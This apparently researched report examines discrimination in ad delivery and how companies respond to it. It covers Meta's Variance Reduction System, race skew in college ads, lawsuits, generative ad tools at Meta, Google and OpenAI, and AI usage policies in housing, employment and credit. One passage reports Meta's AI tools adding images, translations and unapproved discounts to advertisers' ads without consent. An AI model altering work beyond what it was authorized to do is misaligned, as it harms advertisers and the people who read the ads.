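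The correction reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups of viewers shrank, so the audience became more balanced partly because fewer people saw the ad. A landlord trying to fill a flat would have to pay more to reach as many people as before.

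The researchers also declared the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to both sectors, but Black users still made up 55–60% of the audience and the variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, so Meta's system may do better on real job ads. Still, the VRS worked well where a court order required it but barely worked where Meta had volunteered it, which is some of the most direct evidence that the law, and not just Meta's own policy, determined how strong the protection was.

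As an alternative to the VRS, the researchers split the $20 evenly among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. A housing advertiser could not easily copy the method, because Meta does not allow targeting by race and its HEC rules forbid targeting by sex. Meta could do it for the advertiser, as the researchers suggest, using the race estimates it already makes. But dividing spending by people's estimated race would carry the disparate-treatment risk that the VRS seems designed to avoid.

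### College ads, which the settlements left out

If Meta's delivery system causes skew, there is no obvious reason for the skew to be limited to housing, job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested whether it extends to college ads, which Meta does not treat as a Special Ad Category. Federal law prohibits race discrimination by schools that receive federal money, a group that does not include Meta.

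The researchers used an existing difference in enrollment. Black students make up 25% of the student body at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Students at for-profit colleges have also, on average, defaulted on loans more often and earned less than comparable students elsewhere. If Meta's system learned from past behavior, it might steer Black users toward these colleges even when a public university's ad ran at the same time.

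Researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public universities that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. In the first round, each ad showed a campus or a logo, with no faces, and the headlines differed only in the school's name. The researchers targeted the ads at equal numbers of Black and white voters and repeated each test with the locations swapped.

| For-profit college (Black share of students) | Public university (Black share of students) | Runs in which the for-profit ad had a significantly larger Black share |
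|---|---|---|
| Strayer University (79%) | Colorado State University (7%) | 2 of 2 |
| American InterContinental University (29%) | Fort Hays State University (2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Monroe College (42%) | Arizona State University (7%) | 2 of 2 |

In all six runs, the for-profit school's ad went to a larger share of Black users, and in five the gap was too large to attribute to chance, given the number of viewers. Each experiment had at least 1,500 viewers. If both ads in a pair had that many, and about half the viewers were Black, a gap of about three percentage points would just reach significance at the level the researchers chose. In one run, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State was seven points.

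The researchers then used pictures from the schools' own advertising. The for-profit colleges' ads showed Black faces more often, and the public universities' ads showed white faces more often. The gap widened for every pair, from seven points to 11 in one comparison of Strayer with Colorado State, and was statistically significant for all three. Part of this larger skew comes from the advertisers' choice of pictures. A third round used private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users were 52% of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44% for Colorado State's.

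The colleges in a pair differ, which weakens the comparison a little. Black users may be more likely to know Strayer's name or to click on its ad, so Meta's software may have predicted their behavior correctly. The experiment cannot distinguish an accurate prediction from a crude stereotype. According to Brody, Meta's position is that it shows people the ads most relevant to them.

Brody replies that accuracy about a group is no defense, citing *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 railroad segregation case in which the Supreme Court held that low average demand among Black passengers did not justify refusing service to a particular one. Brody used to lead the legal team that developed a lawsuit against Meta over college ads and is arguing for one side, but the argument addresses the main disagreement. That disagreement is whether ads should follow average interest, in which case much of this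 skew is the system working properly, or whether each person should have the same chance to see an opportunity.

Two of the six ads in the VRS evaluation were for public universities, and declaring them as housing ads brought their racial variance below 10%. Meta's correction therefore works on college ads when it is switched on. Meta most likely left education off its sector list because no settlement required the company to include it.

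Skew also occurs outside Meta. Corpus and Koenecke studied Google Search ads for a state agency that wanted to tell men and women equally about help for small businesses. Two campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024 with the same settings except for their goal. In the campaign optimized for clicks, men accounted for 55% of views by users with a known gender label. In the one optimized for further action on the agency's website, men accounted for 48.6%, with no consistent skew from week to week.

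This study had no paired ads, so it could not isolate the cause. It suggests that men's higher click rate may have played a part. Google also infers users' gender, and the calculation leaves out users whose gender Google cannot infer.

The agency responded by running separate campaigns for men and women, which cut men's share in the first campaign from 55% to 52.2% but cost more. An employer who found the same skew in a job ad could not do this on Meta, because the HEC targeting rules that stop employers from excluding women also stop them from paying extra to reach women.

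### Rulings on job and college ads

In Europe, an audit of job ads led to a ruling against Meta. Global Witness, a British campaign group, took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and paid to run them on Facebook. It found that Facebook showed the ads selectively by sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later ruled that Meta had discriminated, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026).

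The institute's rulings are not binding. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, also concluded in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated indirectly by sex.

Meta limits the targeting of job ads in Europe, but it announced its Variance Reduction System only for the United States and Canada. European job ads were therefore protected only by targeting limits, which the 2019 audit had already found insufficient.

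The college audit led a local civil rights group, the Equal Rights Center, to sue Meta in Washington, D.C., on February 11, 2025. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) relies on the audit's finding that for-profit college ads went disproportionately to Black users. The group sued under the D.C. Human Rights Act, which covers businesses that serve the public and is not limited to housing, jobs or credit, so it did not need to fit education into one of those sectors. It also argued that Meta had misled users by promising relevant ads while steering them by race.

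On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case. Meta had argued that she should apply a narrower clause of the Human Rights Act, which prohibits ads indicating that a business will refuse to serve someone. That clause resembles the Fair Housing Act's advertising clause, and nothing in a college ad would violate it. Williams was not persuaded that it applied, according to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Equal Rights Center's *Behind the Scenes* reports that she also rejected Meta's Section 230 defense.

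At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge therefore ruled that the alleged steering would break D.C. law if the group proved it, but did not decide whether Meta did it.

Meta also objected that the complaint did not say how many Black users in the District had received such ads, or how many had enrolled at a for-profit college and done worse as a result. Williams treated this as an argument about the merits, not a reason to end the case, but the objection identifies a real limit of audits. The researchers used voters in North Carolina and Florida, not Washington, and Meta gave them only totals for each location. They can show that a public university's ad reached relatively few Black users and that Meta's system caused the difference, but they cannot identify the people who missed the ad, who would not know they had missed it.

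Someone who was not shown an ad may not have lost a home, job or degree as a result. They might have found the vacancy elsewhere, or, if shown the ad, ignored it or applied and lost out to somebody else. To measure the loss, researchers would have to link ad views to applications and then to outcomes. Meta has the records of ad views, and landlords, employers and colleges have the records of applications and outcomes, so an outside researcher with a $50 ad budget cannot link them.

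## Generative AI tools for advertisers, compared across companies

When Meta began offering generative AI tools to advertisers in 2023, it had been sorting their campaigns into Special Ad Categories for almost four years, so it already had a list of sectors to exclude. Google and OpenAI also sell ads, but Meta's 2019 and 2022 settlements did not bind them. Comparing the three companies helps separate the effect of the settlements from other reasons for caution.

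### Meta's exclusion of November 2023

Meta's new tools created backgrounds for product photos, adjusted images and wrote alternative versions of an advertiser's text. Meyer (2023), writing in Fortune, quoted a Meta vice president as saying the tools would improve performance "for all advertisers". A month after the wider release began, Reuters' *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools* reported that advertisers could not use them in campaigns for housing, employment or credit, in campaigns about social issues, elections or politics, or in ads related to health, pharmaceuticals or financial services.

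Meta said it wanted to understand the risks and build safeguards for "potentially sensitive topics in regulated industries", but it did not mention discrimination or its settlements. Meta has cited legal reasons for other restrictions. Its developer guide attributes Special Ad Categories to a settlement, and it attributes the end of political advertising in the European Union, in October 2025, to an EU regulation.

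The wording of Meta's exclusion shows where part of it came from. The Special Ad Category field already covered housing, employment, credit and politics, so Meta could use it to turn off the new tools for those ads. The field did not cover health or pharmaceuticals. The note also listed both credit and financial services, although financial services largely includes credit, which suggests that Meta joined two existing lists.

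Housing law gives companies a specific reason to worry about software that makes ads. The Fair Housing Act covers any preference an ad indicates, whether in words or pictures. In 1991, a federal appeals court allowed Black home-seekers to sue The New York Times over years of real estate ads that showed almost no Black models. Software that generates images of tenants could repeat that pattern across thousands of ads.

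Generated text carries a similar risk, because the software can add claims the advertiser never made. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, updated in June 2026, gives the example of an advertiser who offers a television "at cheap price". One of the tool's versions changes this to "an unbeatable price". In a rental ad, similar embellishment could add a preference for couples. That risk would have been a good reason to leave housing out at first, but Meta did not give it.

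### From a ban to a delay

The exclusion loosened faster for some than for others. When Meta released more generative tools in about May 2024, it said political campaigns would get none of them, according to MarTech's *Meta rolls out genAI features for advertisers*.

By September 2024, the rule for the whole list was softer. Under the 2023 note, advertisers in these sectors were not currently permitted to use the tools. *Implementing Generative AI API Features for Ads Creative* (Rocha, 2024), a post on Meta's developer blog, explained how outside software could use three of them. According to a footnote in the post, the same sectors, and now some countries, "may not have immediate access to all generative AI features".

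The reason had also changed. Rocha described the delay as Meta's usual approach to testing new products and did not mention regulated industries. By May 2025, Meta was citing regulation again, in its terms for an early access program that let a small share of advertisers try unfinished features. According to Swipe Insight's *Meta Launches Early Access Program for Advertisers* (2025), the same sectors might still have to wait because they were highly regulated and generative AI was a sensitive subject. Meta also planned to consult outside policy groups and advertisers before deciding on safeguards.

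It is unclear whether a landlord can use Meta's text and image tools today. Meta's June 2026 guide explains how to turn on text generation, image expansion and background generation, and it lists no excluded sectors. The guide to Special Ad Categories, updated a month earlier, sets out targeting limits for housing, employment and financial ads but no limits on generative tools. Meta may have dropped the exclusion, or it may enforce it inside its ad-buying software, where a landlord would not see the option. Background generation works only with ads that draw on a product catalog, so it would be of little use to most landlords and employers.

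### Automated audience tools

Meta has clearly opened a different kind of AI to these advertisers. Advantage+ Audience predicts who will respond to an ad and searches for those people, rather than writing anything. It treats most of the advertiser's own choices as suggestions. In August 2023, the advertising consultant Jon Loomer wrote that it did not work with Special Ad Categories.

Meta first relaxed the rule for Advantage+ Shopping, a campaign type that automates most settings and mainly suits online shops. Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories for ASC* noted that such campaigns were not a natural fit for credit, jobs or housing. Meta made a bigger change around November 2025, bringing Advantage+ Audience and related tools to housing, employment and financial campaigns, according to The Thread's *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*. Advertisers still could not choose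 an age range or a gender. Meta's early results showed a lower cost per result in several types of campaign.

Jon Loomer's *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting* found the tool on by default for these campaigns, while Meta's help page still described a related tool as unavailable. Loomer had never understood the old ban. He argued that limits on choosing people by age or sex made sense as protection against discrimination, but that automated targeting should, if anything, reduce discrimination.

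Auditors found demographic bias in Special Ad Audience, which is a reason to doubt that. Advantage+ Audience may do better, but Meta has not published a comparable test. The VRS might correct a skewed result, but not if Meta counts the eligible audience after the software has narrowed the pool.

Meta opened these tools to housing advertisers about seven months before court supervision ended. If Advantage+ Audience counted as a new targeting option, it had to go through the government's 30-day review. So either the settlement did not cover the tool or the government let it through, and in both cases the settlement had not kept the tool closed in the last months before it opened.

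### Google's separate lists

Google restricts the targeting of housing and job ads in much the same way as Meta. Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* groups housing, employment and consumer finance as "access to opportunities". In the United States and Canada, advertisers in these sectors cannot target by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. Google's stated reason is equitable access.

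The traits on this list follow the statutes closely. Marital status comes from ECOA, and parental status resembles the Fair Housing Act's familial status. Like Meta, Google applies one set of limits to all three sectors, but its location limits are looser. An advertiser can target a one-kilometer radius around a point, while Meta's minimum in Canada is 25 kilometers, which covers 625 times the area. A one-kilometer circle can fit inside a single neighborhood, so it can serve as a proxy for race nearly as well as a ZIP code can.

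Google uses a different list for ads that its AI makes. In a Performance Max campaign, Google's software assembles ads and places them across its services. An advertiser enters a web address, and the software writes headlines and suggests or generates images. In March 2026, Google's *How to build a Performance Max asset group using generative AI* warned that Google may refuse pages related to certain topics within politics, government, health and religion, or to sensitive products. It did not name housing, employment or credit, but its list ended with "other sensitive issues", so Google could still turn away a landlord's website.

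The same tool can generate pictures of adults but not of children. A letting agent could therefore ask it for pictures of tenants and might get only young, white people. Google tells advertisers to check that the results comply with the law.

Google treats discrimination as depending on who sees an ad, and the risks of AI-generated content as depending on the ad's subject. This division is reasonable, but it leaves out the fair housing risk in the ad's words and pictures.

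Google's targeting rules can also burden advertisers outside the three sectors if Google misclassifies their ads. When Google flags an ad, the advertiser can stop targeting it by age, gender or ZIP code, rewrite the ad or website, or appeal. Repeated violations can lead to suspension. If Google mistook a furniture shop's ad for "apartment-sized sofas" for a housing ad, the shop would have to give up this targeting, reword the ad or wait for the appeal.

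### OpenAI's ad policy through 2026

OpenAI published its first ad policy in March 2026 and had revised it seven times by November. It bans ads for individual jobs and homes, while Meta and Google accept such ads but limit their audience. OpenAI's treatment of credit is closer to ordinary vetting. It may approve ads for mortgages, credit cards, car loans, personal loans and insurance, case by case, from advertisers in the United States. It does not allow ads for credit repair or debt settlement.

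OpenAI prohibits financial ads outside the United States unless it gives specific approval. Its limits on lenders are therefore looser in the US, where ECOA applies, so US anti-discrimination law is probably not the reason for them. Health ads follow the same pattern. OpenAI may accept ads from US hospitals, dentists and health insurers, but it generally prohibits medical ads from other countries. OpenAI more likely set these limits because it began with the market whose licenses it knows how to check.

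That could also explain why OpenAI allows ads for mortgages but not for individual flats. OpenAI can ask to see a bank's license, but an employer filling one vacancy or a landlord with one flat usually has nothing similar, and there are a great many such advertisers. OpenAI does allow ads for job boards and property sites, where it can vet one business instead of thousands. It could have adopted these rules without fearing discrimination claims, though such a fear would favor the same rules.

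The policy's change log supports part of this explanation. In April, OpenAI ended its blanket block on ads in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice. In July it spelled out which financial and health ads were eligible and in which markets. In August it recorded that licensed lawyers could advertise in the United States. It also "clarified" its stance on housing and job listings that month, without explaining what the clarification was. In September it made clear that it could decline ads that conflicted with its business interests or competitive position, so commercial motives may also affect which ads run.

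OpenAI expects to open more categories as its review systems mature. It has given licensed professions access so far, but as of November 20 it still prohibited ads for individual jobs and homes.

OpenAI also restricts the conversations in which ads may appear. It does not place ads where a user reveals housing instability, serious financial hardship or urgent legal trouble. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an eviction notice should therefore not see an ad for a personal loan, even from an approved lender. This rule protects people because they are vulnerable, whatever their race or sex, so it would not have come from a settlement over discriminatory advertising.

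### How well the settlements explain the differences

If settlements drove these exclusions, the company under court order should restrict housing, employment and credit the most.

| | Meta | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by the 2019 or 2022 settlement | Yes, with court supervision until June 2026 | No | No |
| Ads for individual jobs and homes | Accepts them, with limits on targeting | Accepts them, with limits on targeting in the US and Canada | Prohibits them |
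| Credit ads | Accepts them, with limits on targeting | Accepts them, with limits on targeting in the US and Canada | Approves US lenders case by case |
| Generative ad tools for these sectors | Barred them in 2023; current position unclear | Does not name them among the exclusions | Sets no special limit in its tool terms |

The prediction holds for ad targeting and delivery, which the settlements covered. Meta has the tighter location rule and built the VRS, while Google's page on restricted targeting describes no comparable correction. But Google adopted similar limits without being a party to either settlement. It may have learned from Facebook's lawsuits, since the same statutes could expose it to similar claims.

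The prediction is less accurate for generative tools. Meta did exclude housing, employment and credit when Google's list did not name them. But the settlements were about who sees an ad, and they did not require Meta to withhold its writing tools from landlords. Meta also excluded drug companies and political campaigns, which were not part of the housing, employment and credit claims. The prediction fails on whether an ad can run at all, because OpenAI has the strictest rule for job and housing ads.

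Fear of misinformation explains the political exclusions on these lists much better than any settlement does. When Meta announced its exclusion, lawmakers were warning that such tools could speed up election misinformation, and Google planned to block political keywords from its image tool. Since January 2024, Meta has also required political advertisers to flag media that they have digitally created or altered. The developer guide contains no such flag for housing or job ads, and deepfakes in housing ads seem to have caused little concern.

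Brand safety, the wish to keep ads and the company's own product away from offensive or embarrassing material, fits OpenAI's bans on gambling, alcohol and dating apps. It may also explain why Google's list includes religion. It explains the restrictions on jobs and homes less well, because these are ordinary things to advertise, although many fake rental ads would damage users' trust.

Gradual testing explains why exclusions loosen, and it fits Meta's move from a ban to a delay and OpenAI's promise of more categories. But a company that releases a product in stages still has to decide who waits, and in both 2023 and 2025 Meta chose regulated industries. Anti-discrimination law is one of the kinds of regulation that apply to those industries, alongside rules on drugs, finance and elections. The settlements probably had a more practical effect, giving Meta a shared label for three sectors and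 a way to turn features off for them.

### Who is responsible for an ad the AI rewrites

Advertisers whom Meta shut out of its AI tools lost some convenience, but they also avoided having AI change their ads without approval. In October 2026, the online bookseller Bookshop.org found that Meta's AI had added an illustration to one of its ads after an account update opted it in (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). The agency Exverus found translated text and generated images in campaigns where nobody had turned those features on, and it pulled live ads to remove them. In November, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) described ads offering discounts that businesses had not approved, even with promotions switched off.

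If an AI tool adds an unwanted drawing to a bookseller's ad, the result is an annoyance, but if it adds a phrase about families to a rental ad, the ad could break the law. Courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand a housing ad, so a landlord may not be able to defend it by saying that software wrote the words.

Meta had planned to put this risk on advertisers explicitly. A proposed section of its commercial terms made them "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features created or changed, including features Meta itself turned on, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), which drew on the trade magazine Adweek. Earlier wording also made advertisers responsible, but on the assumption that they had chosen to use the tools.

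Meta has since paused the new terms, and the existing rules stay in force, according to Reuters' *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (2026). The pause does not mean that Meta has reconsidered the AI clause. Hutchinson's *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (2026) traced the delay to a different change, which might have let Meta collect data from the websites of businesses that use Facebook or Instagram. Publishers and regulators objected to that change. Meta's stated aim is to "take our time to get this right", according to Tameez's *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (2026).

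The existing terms favor Meta. Advertisers must cover Meta's losses from third-party claims, and Meta's liability is capped at the greater of $100 or the fees the advertiser paid over the previous twelve months. A landlord who spent $2,000 on ads in a year could recover at most $2,000 from Meta.

These contracts only settle who ultimately pays, so a tenant who never signed Meta's terms can still sue Meta. As a safeguard, Meta's system pauses some ads with generated text until the advertiser has previewed the wording and activated them.

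OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on November 10, go further than Meta's current terms. They allow OpenAI's tools to write or translate ads and apply the results automatically, depending on the campaign's settings, and to tailor an ad to a user's current conversation with ChatGPT. The advertiser is responsible for every version that runs and must cover OpenAI's losses from claims about it. The terms forbid advertisers to supply data on race, disability or financial distress but contain no special rule for lenders.

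The tool could therefore reword an approved mortgage lender's ad for a user who has just mentioned a new baby or a recent move from Mexico. The lender would not need to upload anything about that person, because the conversation already contains those details. The lender can turn the tool off, but if it leaves the tool on, it is responsible for wording it may never have seen.

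## Where the sector lists in usage policies come from

A provider's usage policy covers more people than ad rules, which affect only companies that advertise. It applies to everyone who uses the provider's models, including a landlord who buys no ads but asks a chatbot to rank rental applicants. Several large providers limit this kind of use, and their policies describe the restricted sectors in enough detail to compare them with the laws that may have inspired them.

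### The current lists

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include housing, employment, education, insurance, "financial activities and credit", law, medicine and essential government services. They also include critical infrastructure, product safety components, migration, and a combined entry for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. These are examples, so OpenAI can apply the rule to other areas. Under a separate rule, a licensed professional must be appropriately involved when someone builds a tool that gives other people advice requiring a license.

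Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models lists and defines eleven "High-risk Areas". Three cover advice to individuals on law, medicine and personal finance. The other eight cover decisions about people in credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication, which includes immigration. In every area, a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the user must tell the affected person that AI produced it. Anthropic bans using Claude to make or suggest criminal justice decisions.

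The housing entry covers approving, denying or ranking rental applications, ending tenancies, and starting evictions or foreclosures. A landlord who asks Claude to rank ten applicants must review the ranking and tell the applicants about it. Anthropic exempts internal summaries, so the same landlord may ask for a paragraph on each applicant without doing either. The difference may be small in practice, because a summary that opens with a missed rent payment can influence the landlord's decision much as a ranking would.

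Google, Meta and Microsoft have shorter rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights if they are made without human supervision in "high-risk domains", and gives seven examples of such domains. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bars discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in several sectors, but does not require human review. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for its enterprise AI services mostly describes effects instead of sectors. It requires human oversight of applications that could injure someone or have a consequential impact on their legal or financial position, job prospects, "life opportunities" or human rights.

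| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Human supervision | No discrimination | Not listed |
| Employment | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Human supervision | No discrimination | Human oversight |
| Credit and finance | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Human supervision | No discrimination in credit | Human oversight |
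| Insurance | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Human supervision | Not listed | Not listed |
| Medicine | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Human supervision | No unlicensed practice | Human oversight if it could cause injury |
| Law | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Human supervision | No unlicensed practice | Human oversight |
| Education | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
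| Government benefits | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Human supervision | No discrimination in "economic benefits" | Not listed |
| Migration | Human review | Human review, disclosure | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Law enforcement | OpenAI's approval, human review | Decisions banned | Not listed | Not listed | Some facial recognition banned |
| Critical infrastructure | Human review | Human control of equipment | Not listed | Banned if it risks injury | Not listed |
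| Product safety components | Human review | Human control of equipment | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Most providers also ban attacks on infrastructure, but the table leaves those bans out. The Meta column covers Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. Models that Meta sells through its own service fall under a separate policy, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

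The Llama policy would allow a bank to let the model refuse loans without human review, as long as the refusals were not discriminatory or otherwise unlawful or harmful. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google policies would require a person to review the refusals even if the model treated every group alike.

### How bans became conditions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective that September, banned businesses outright from making automated decisions about employment, eligibility for financial products, and eligibility for housing, "including leases and home loans". It also banned parole and sentencing decisions. But a business could use Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed the content and the business disclosed the AI. In its first years, Anthropic was strictest in almost exactly the housing, employment and credit (HEC)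 sectors and more lenient about professional advice.

On June 6, 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced those bans with conditions. An employer could use Claude to screen résumés if a qualified professional reviewed the decisions and the employer disclosed the use of AI. Anthropic kept the phrase about leases and home loans. It added insurance, school admissions and testing, and journalism that AI generates and publishes automatically. Neither civil rights law nor licensing explains the inclusion of journalism.

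Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the conditions to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses, effective September 15, 2025. This left it unclear whether the conditions covered an employer's internal résumé screener, since applicants never see its output. The current policy applies the conditions to anyone who uses Claude to make a listed recommendation, which clearly includes the employer. Anthropic has also dropped journalism from the list, added public benefits and immigration, and moved mortgages from housing to credit.

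Google made a similar change. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (March 14, 2023) banned automated decisions in finance, law, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare, with no mention of human supervision. It listed the ban under misinformation. The December 2024 version kept all seven sectors but prohibited only unsupervised decisions with a "material detrimental impact". The new wording is much more permissive for lenders and employers, but Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. If so, Google had probably never objected to a bank using its models with a loan officer in charge. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its models for medical software, still contains the flat ban.

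OpenAI's early rules focused on advice. Its *Usage policies* (2023), updated that February, prohibited the unauthorized practice of law, tailored legal or financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed, and telling people whether they had a particular health condition. Consumer products in medicine, finance and law also had to carry a disclaimer. Other headings covered economic harm and "high risk government decision-making". In its changelog, OpenAI described this version as guidance on industries it considered high risk.

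OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, listed thirteen areas in which nobody could automate "high-stakes decisions" without human review. The 2026 version kept the areas, merging two of them, and changed "decisions" to "actions", which include transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The change fits the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If an agent files a tenant's housing benefit application with the wrong income, the tenant may lose the money even though nobody has made a decision about them.

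OpenAI also changed its rule on licensed advice. The 2025 rule prohibited the "provision" of such advice without a licensed professional, which could be read as covering someone who asked ChatGPT about their own rash. The 2026 rule applies to people who build or offer tools for others.

### Other laws with similar lists

Parts of these lists could have come from several laws other than the three civil rights statutes, and some of those laws also cover the HEC sectors.

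The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that compile reports on individuals, which others use to decide who is eligible for credit, insurance or a job. Regulators also apply it to tenant screening. Reporting companies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and must investigate disputes. A lender or employer that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so.

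A company that sells information about people has good reason to stop customers from using it in these sectors, because such uses could unintentionally make the company a credit reporting agency. In 2012, the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle a federal complaint that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Act. Spokeo had added a term forbidding such uses, but the government alleged that it had done too little to enforce the term. A model that searches the web for facts about a job applicant and passes them to the employer might raise the question of whether its provider is also a credit reporting agency.

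Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but people who consent can still ask for a human to intervene.

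American legislators later added sectors to the European wording. Virginia's 2021 privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling that leads to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". It defines those as decisions about financial and lending services, housing, insurance, education enrollment, criminal justice, employment, healthcare and basic necessities. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination has a similar list that adds legal services and essential government services.

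Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services, including credit; law enforcement; migration; and courts and elections. The Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission published a draft with the same eight areas in April 2021, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google issued the policies described above. Employers and lenders using a high-risk system must assign someone to oversee it and must tell people when it helps make decisions about them. A separate part of the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

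Professional licensing covers advice more than decisions. US states license lawyers and doctors and penalize people who practice without a license, and many investment advisers must register with federal or state regulators. A chatbot cannot hold a law license, so the usual solution is to have a lawyer review its work, regardless of the client's race or sex.

### Matching each sector to a law

The table leaves out licensing, which mainly concerns the entries for medicine and law.

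| Area | Three civil rights statutes | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Virginia (2021) | Colorado (2024) | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Yes | Tenant screening | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Life and health |
| Medicine | No | No | Yes | Yes | Access to care |
| Law | No | No | Criminal justice | Legal services | Courts |
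| Education | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government benefits | No | A few | Basic necessities | Yes | Yes |
| Migration | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Law enforcement | No | No | Criminal justice | No | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Product safety components | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Every law in the table covers employment and credit, so finding them in a policy is poor evidence that any one law influenced it. Any company thinking about serious decisions would probably include them without legal advice. Areas that only some of the laws cover are more useful evidence.

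The inclusion of housing suggests an American legal source. The EU Act covers public housing assistance as a kind of benefit, but not a private landlord's choice of tenant or a seller's choice of buyer. Anthropic's early phrase "leases and home loans" also resembles the scope of the Fair Housing Act, which covers both renting and financing homes, but the phrase is ordinary English, so the resemblance is at most weak evidence. Virginia had already put housing on a list that draws as much on European privacy law as on the Fair Housing Act, and a provider could have copied it from there without having a civil rights lawsuit in mind.

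The entries for migration, critical infrastructure and product safety components suggest that the lists draw on the EU AI Act. "Product safety components" is a technical category in European product law, and a company listing the decisions that matter most to people would be unlikely to come up with it. The dates also fit. In January 2024, a month after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act, OpenAI's list of high-stakes domains began with law enforcement and migration.

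All eight of Colorado's areas appear on OpenAI's 2025 list. The other five entries are critical infrastructure, product safety components, migration, law enforcement and national security. The EU Act covers all of those except national security, which it expressly excludes. OpenAI's list is therefore almost exactly the Colorado and EU lists combined. OpenAI may not have built it that way, but the match suggests its policy follows current AI regulation more closely than the 1960s and 1970s statutes.

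Anthropic's list resembles Annex III in some details. Its employment entry includes evaluating a worker's "performance or behavior", and Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior. Anthropic's education entry includes findings of academic misconduct, and Annex III covers software that detects cheating in tests. Both documents include triage, asylum and arbitration, though housing is again the main exception to the resemblance.

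In medicine and law, licensing explains at least the rules on advice better than any list of sectors does. OpenAI's 2023 policy used the legal term "unauthorized practice of law", and Llama's policy prohibits the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession". Anthropic requires reviewers to hold a license wherever the law requires one for the activity. Licensing laws have also begun to address AI. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson, connects the revised OpenAI and Anthropic policies with state restrictions on AI therapy in Illinois, Nevada and Utah. It describes the policies and laws as closely aligned, but this does not establish that one caused the other.

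Licensing does not explain all of Anthropic's rules on advice. The rules cover preparing someone's tax return, which people in most US states can do for pay without a professional license. Anthropic seems to have included it because of the consequences of mistakes.

The evidence that the sector lists came from the Fair Credit Reporting Act is the weakest. The Act could explain why insurance appears beside credit and employment, but so could the Virginia and Colorado laws. None of the AI policies compared here cites it. Settilo, a small data service, does cite it in its terms, which forbid customers to use its data for credit, insurance, employment or tenant screening decisions.

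### The condition has a different source from the list

Anti-discrimination law might explain why a policy covers housing, but not why it requires human review. None of the three civil rights statutes requires a person to check a decision, and a lender can break the law whether a loan officer or software rejects applicants because of their race. The human review requirement fits better with Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns whether a person took part in the decision, and with licensing, which concerns who is qualified to make it.

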